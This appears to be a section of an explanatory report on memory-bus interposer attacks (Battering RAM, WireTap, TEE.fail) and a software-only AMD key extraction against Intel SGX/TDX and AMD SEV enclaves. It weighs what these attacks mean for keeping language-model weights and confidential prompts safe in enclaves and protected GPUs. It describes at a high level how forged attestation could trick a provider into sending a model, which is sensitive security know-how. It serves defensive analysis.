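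AMD's Zen 5 server processors can hide ciphertext from the host's software, but the ciphertext still travels between the processor and the memory chips. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues recovered an enclave's access patterns by reading unencrypted addresses from that connection (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*). The equipment was thought to cost around $170,000, which made such attacks seem unlikely.

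### Three cheap attacks on server memory

In autumn 2025, researchers demonstrated three attacks that need far cheaper equipment. Each uses an interposer between a memory module and its socket, so someone must open the server to install it. Battering RAM, which KU Leuven researchers developed with the University of Birmingham, manipulates the signals to reach memory that should be off limits, according to KU Leuven. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only reads the signals, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The same group extended WireTap to newer memory in a third attack, which *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises.

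| Attack | Processors | Equipment | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel with SGX and AMD with SEV, DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Data in protected memory |
| WireTap | Intel with SGX, DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel with SGX or TDX and AMD Zen 5 with SEV-SNP, DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys inside an AMD virtual machine |

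*TEE.fail* (2025) reports that the DDR4 attacks apply to Intel's 3rd-generation Xeons, while its own attack applies to the 4th and 5th generations and to Xeon 6. Together, the attacks cover the large-memory processors that made it practical to run whole language models in SGX. TEE.fail also requires control of the host's operating system, which a server's owner already has.

A thief with a stolen attestation key can pose as an enclave and wait for the provider to send the model. Like the three teams, the thief wouldn't need to read the network's weights from memory. The Intel machines that Chuang and colleagues attacked were fully up to date, so a provider who checked their status would have seen nothing wrong.

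The effect extends to protected GPUs, although the researchers did not break the GPU itself. They presented an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own, alongside a forged TDX report. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, then passed Nvidia's attestation while running without TEE protection. A user of such a service could send confidential prompts to a machine whose owner can read them. Gu and colleagues point out that Nvidia's design inherits the threat assumptions of the processor's TEE.

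### When "out of scope" is an adequate answer

Intel says that physical attacks like TEE.fail remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. An article on Wombatech (2025) reports that Nvidia also excludes physical attacks. Designs for large models have adopted the exclusion. For example, *PAL\*M* (2026), which attests properties of models on TDX and H100 hardware, excludes attacks on the memory bus.

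In a technical paper, Intel (2026) rates the confidentiality of SGX and TDX memory against physical attacks as "partial" and states that neither of its two protection modes prevents replay. The encryption is meant to withstand an attacker who sees the ciphertext only once, as when someone steals a memory module. Intel suggests that software mix random values into easily guessed data. This takes extra memory, and it only enlarges the attacker's dictionary unless the values change at every write.

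As with the loss of replay protection, the vendors' answer can be enough for a model on a rented server if the customer trusts the cloud company to guard its machines. It does not cover attacks by the company's own maintenance staff or by a government that gains access to the building, both of which KU Leuven mentions.

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects to the vendors' reply, and the objection is plainly right when the model runs on the customer's own machine. A customer who attacks the enclave can open the server at leisure and may gain a model worth far more than $1,000. MLCapsule therefore needs hardware that withstands physical attacks by the customer, and Intel's current server processors do not.

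Stolen keys also put cloud customers at risk, because an attacker can extract a key from a server at home and use it to impersonate a machine in a data centre. Customers therefore need to know where the attested processor is, which ordinary attestation does not show. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now verify that a machine belongs to a known cloud, or accept only listed processors in secure locations. Intel told the researchers that microcode cannot change the memory encryption of existing chips, so these checks are likely to remain necessary for years.

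Location checks would not have stopped an attack that appeared in May 2026. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes using software alone to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The chip uses this secret to derive the key that signs its attestation reports, so an attacker who has the secret could presumably forge reports showing any firmware version, including the latest. The vendors' exclusion of physical attacks does not cover this attack, and a dishonest administrator could carry it out even in a well-guarded data centre. AMD certifies each processor family separately, so customers can refuse Milan machines and accept newer ones.
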